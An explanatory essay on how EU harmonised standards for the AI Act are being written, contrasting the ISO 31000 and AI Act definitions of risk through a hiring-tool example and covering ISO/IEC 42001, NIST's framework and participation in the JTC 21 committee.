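The European Commission explains the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, checks the finished text against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can instead use its own method, but then it has to show that the method is good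 enough.

In a 2016 dispute over crushed stone in an Irish building, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these standards are part of EU law. In a 2024 case about toy standards, it found an overriding public interest in letting people see them.

For AI, the work falls to JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC founded in 2021. Its members have to decide both technical details and how to protect people's fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes the decisions about rights as "broader discretionary choices".

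The committee's first standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, July 2026). It gained legal force on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, after amendments this year (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

### Two definitions of risk

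ISO 31000, the general risk management standard that Campos compared Anthropic's scaling policy against, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organization using the standard. The effect can be good or bad, so a company that might sell twice as much as it planned faces a risk.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The definition doesn't specify whose harm counts, but the rest of the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination.

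| | ISO 31000 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | The organization's objectives | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Who decides what matters | The organization | Legislators |
| Can risk be good? | Yes | No |
| People outside the organization | Count if they affect its objectives, or if it has made their welfare an objective | Count in any case |

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen 10,000 job applicants, and the tool wrongly rejects 200 of them. Two of the 200 sue, and each lawsuit costs the company $50,000. Fixing the tool would cost $300,000.

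If the company counts only its own losses, the fault costs it 2 × $50,000 = $100,000. Leaving the tool alone is $200,000 cheaper than fixing it, and fixing it becomes cheaper only if at least seven applicants sue. The calculation leaves out the other 198 people, who didn't sue, perhaps because they never learned that a machine had rejected them.

Under the Act's definition, the tool has harmed 200 people, or 2 percent of applicants. The repair would cost $1,500 for each of them, or $300,000 in total. Suppose 20 of them would have been hired, and each lost $20,000 by having to take a worse job. Their combined loss would be $400,000, which is more than the cost of the repair even without counting the other 180 people's lost chance.

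The company could reach the same answer using ISO 31000. If it makes fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, each wrongful rejection directly affects that objective. The standard allows this, and a company with a strong public mission might do it. But its managers can drop the objective in a bad year, and the applicants have no say.

A fine could also narrow the gap. A 5 percent chance of a $5 million fine adds $250,000 to the company's expected losses, bringing them to $350,000 and making the repair worthwhile. If the chance of the fine is only 2 percent, the total is $200,000, and the company again saves money by leaving the fault unrepaired.

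### Why the EU turned down ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published two AI standards in 2023 that build on the management tradition. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies and procedures an organization uses to control its AI work. An auditor can certify a company under 42001, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and doesn't show that any particular product is safe.

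Many companies hoped that 42001 would also satisfy the AI Act. In January 2024, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) told clients it expected CEN and CENELEC to adopt the standard and the standard to gain harmonized status, which carries a presumption of conformity.

Later that year, the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* gave them reason to doubt this. The center is the Commission's research service, though the brief doesn't necessarily state official policy. The brief found that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organizations using AI, whereas standards for the Act must address risks to individuals. It described 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, but described some of its clauses as potentially useful.

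The European Commission then formally assessed the standard and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements, citing "foundational differences" between the two texts' concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

Because of this definition, a company certified under 42001 now has more work to do before it can claim a presumption of conformity, though it is unclear how much more. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) says that companies already using 42001 can map the Act's obligations onto their existing system instead of starting again.

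The two standards also differ less than their definitions do. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. The company with the hiring tool would therefore have to record that it had wrongly rejected 200 people. But it would be freer than under the Act to decide that other objectives mattered more.

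The Joint Research Centre also wanted standards to focus on products rather than organizations, and to set requirements precise enough to verify. A management standard would still have fallen short even if it had adopted the Act's definition of "risk".

### A vocabulary from medical devices

JTC 21 is also writing its own risk standard, prEN 18228. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The draft covers ISO 31000 in a one-page annex and fundamental rights in five pages.

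The draft is still in consultation. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the German comment period as September 11 to November 11, 2026. Following the draft gives a company no presumption of conformity until the committee finishes the standard and the Commission accepts it.

The committee borrowed heavily from medical device standards to replace the managers' vocabulary. The draft takes its definition of "risk management" from a guide for writing such standards, and "risk management file" from ISO 14971, the main standard on the risks of medical devices.

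| Term in the draft | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Screening applicants for warehouse jobs |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | An employer also uses the tool to fill office jobs |
| Hazard | The tool treats a gap in employment as a sign of unreliability |
| Hazardous situation | Someone who spent two years caring for a child applies |
| Harm | The employer turns down a qualified woman |
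| Risk acceptability criterion | The tool wrongly rejects no more than 1 percent of applicants |

The tool wrongly rejects 2 percent, so it fails if the limit is 1 percent. The tool's provider, usually the company that sells it, sets that limit. The draft requires providers to choose objective criteria but doesn't specify which levels of risk are acceptable. A limit of 3 percent would be equally objective, and the tool would pass.

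Two rules limit this freedom. The provider must consider the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. The Act also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and doesn't list cost, such as a $300,000 bill, as an exception. An authority could use either rule to challenge a limit of 3 percent, though the first would help little if most hiring tools were equally bad.

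The rule that lets providers set the limit probably came with the borrowed vocabulary. ISO 14971 contains almost the same sentence about acceptability criteria, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". This is better evidence of the vocabulary's influence than a matching word would be, because the committee adopted a rule about who decides as well as the terms. But the committee may have chosen ISO 14971 as a source because its members liked the rule.

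A rule can also work differently outside its original field. Before a company can sell a heart pump in the EU, an independent body has to examine its safety file. The AI Act lets providers assess their own hiring tools, and most other high-risk systems outside regulated products. Nobody outside the company then has to approve its limit before the tool goes on sale. Khlaaf and Myers West made a similar complaint about AI companies' safety cases.

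Rights also fit this vocabulary less well than injuries do. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails and how badly a failure hurts the patient. If a hiring tool treats women worse than men, a court will ask whether the difference was justified, and a low probability of it happening doesn't justify it. The drafters evidently saw the difficulty, since their annex on fundamental rights has a section on setting criteria for interference with those rights.

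### Trustworthy AI and acceptable risk

The EU also promised that the Act would promote "trustworthy" AI. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argue that the EU merged two ideas by treating an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable.

The merger matters because experts and providers decide whether a risk is acceptable, while members of the public decide for themselves whether to trust a system. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt reviewed research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI and found that trust depends on much more than the level of risk. They doubt that the EU can engineer trust by certifying products, and warn that people may trust a system more or less than it deserves.

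An applicant might accept that any hiring process makes mistakes 2 percent of the time but still distrust the tool because nobody will explain or reconsider a rejection. Another might trust a poor tool because it carries a CE mark. Neither applicant's level of trust is good evidence of whether the tool works.

In the EU's defense, regulators can't inspect trustworthiness, so a law needs something more concrete that they can check, such as an error rate. The Act also requires transparency and human oversight, and its final text gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The 2021 proposal that Laux and colleagues analyzed did not contain that right. The merger is therefore less complete in the law than in the way the EU promotes the law.

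*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), a separate article by the same researchers, considers who should answer the moral questions. A standards committee could answer them itself, but it has little democratic authority to do so. It could write down whatever people already agree on, which would leave the hard cases to AI developers. The researchers prefer a third option, under which standards would require developers to test their systems and publish the results, so that people closer to each use can judge them.

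The draft risk standard looks more like the second option. An applicant who knew that the provider had chosen 3 percent could at least object to the number. Under the third option, the provider would have to publish both the limit and the test results.

### NIST's framework and the deleted words

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is voluntary. NIST wrote it over 18 months with contributions from more than 240 organizations.

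NIST's framework combines the two traditions. Like ISO 31000, it covers both good and bad consequences of AI. Like the AI Act, it measures risk by how likely and how serious the consequences are. It lists harm to people, organizations and ecosystems side by side, so the company with the hiring tool would have to consider both its own $100,000 and the 200 applicants. The company would decide how to weigh them, because each organization sets its own risk tolerance. But NIST says that development and deployment should stop safely if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present.

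NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including being safe and "fair – with harmful bias managed".

After the change of president in 2025, NIST removed similar words from other documents. In March, Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent revised agreements to members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits working with the institute, which NIST would soon rename. The agreements no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and instead prioritized economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias".

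The revised agreement dropped tasks as well as words. The old one had encouraged members to help find and fix models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth, and to develop ways to trace the origin of AI-generated content. We can't separate the effects of these two changes. The most likely explanation for both is that the goal changed first, since President Trump had revoked the previous administration's main AI order on his first day in office.

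A partner's agreement is closer to an operative goal than a press release is because it states what the partner is supposed to do, but it doesn't show what researchers did next. A university lab studying unfair hiring tools with its own money could have continued, while one that depended on NIST for data or access would have had more trouble. Comparing the consortium's projects before and after March 2025 would show how much of the work stopped.

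In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan set no deadline and didn't call for a change to the framework's definition of risk.

Such deletions can matter more when they remove a recommended practice. The 2023 framework recommends that organizations prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks, on the reasoning that a varied team will notice more problems. Deleting a passing mention of climate change from a list of examples would probably not change anyone's work.

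State law could give such edits more force. NIST publishes a profile for generative AI as a companion to the framework. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially complies with the latest version of that profile. If NIST drops a risk from the profile, a company relying on this defense has less reason to look for that risk. The law also accepts other recognized frameworks, so a company could follow a broader one.

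### Who takes part

Vocabulary may matter less than who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated JTC 21.

The European Commission replied that it had no official statistics on the committee's membership. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that the work needs industry expertise and that companies will be the main users of the standards.

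The questionnaire doesn't settle the matter. An "independent" expert may consult for a large technology company, which is why the complainants wanted consultants to name their clients. Counting experts also gives the same weight to someone who drafts clauses every week and someone who attends twice a year.

Outsiders can't easily check who employs the committee's experts, because its online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not their employer. In their code of conduct, CEN and CENELEC also tell participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that isn't in the official minutes.

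Public-interest groups do take part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group for the risk and quality standards. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The consumer organization ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but the money has to cover their work on all standards, from toys to machinery.

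Time pressure made it harder for newcomers to join. In October 2025, with the standards running late, CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. The trade union confederation ETUC (2025) reported that the two bodies also asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), anyone could still comment through the consultation, but if the final vote was skipped, the comments would be addressed only in the next version. A group that couldn't afford to send someone earlier therefore had little chance to change the first version.

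The Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026, without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still asked the Commission to secure more transparency from the standards bodies, a request she announced two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

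JTC 21's draft uses the Act's definition of risk instead of ISO's because the Commission had asked for standards that protect individuals. Commission officials attended the meetings, and in February 2025 the Commission reviewed every draft. It could also refuse to give a finished standard legal force, as it had refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, so even a committee full of industry experts had good reason to use the Act's definition. Participation is a poor explanation for the difference, because DIN, BSI and other European bodies belong to both ISO and CEN, and many of the same organizations helped to produce both definitions.

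Who took part could explain more about what the committee left open. A provider, large or small, that wants to keep its costs down will prefer to set its own limit on wrongful rejections. Trade unions and consumer groups have more reason to want a fixed limit. But engineers who had spent their careers working with ISO 14971 might have left the limit to providers out of habit, whoever employed them.

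The committee's working papers could help decide between these explanations. If someone proposed a fixed limit and company experts argued it down, the companies' participation mattered more. If nobody proposed one, the habits that came with the medical device vocabulary are a better explanation. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict those papers to the organizations that cooperate in their work.
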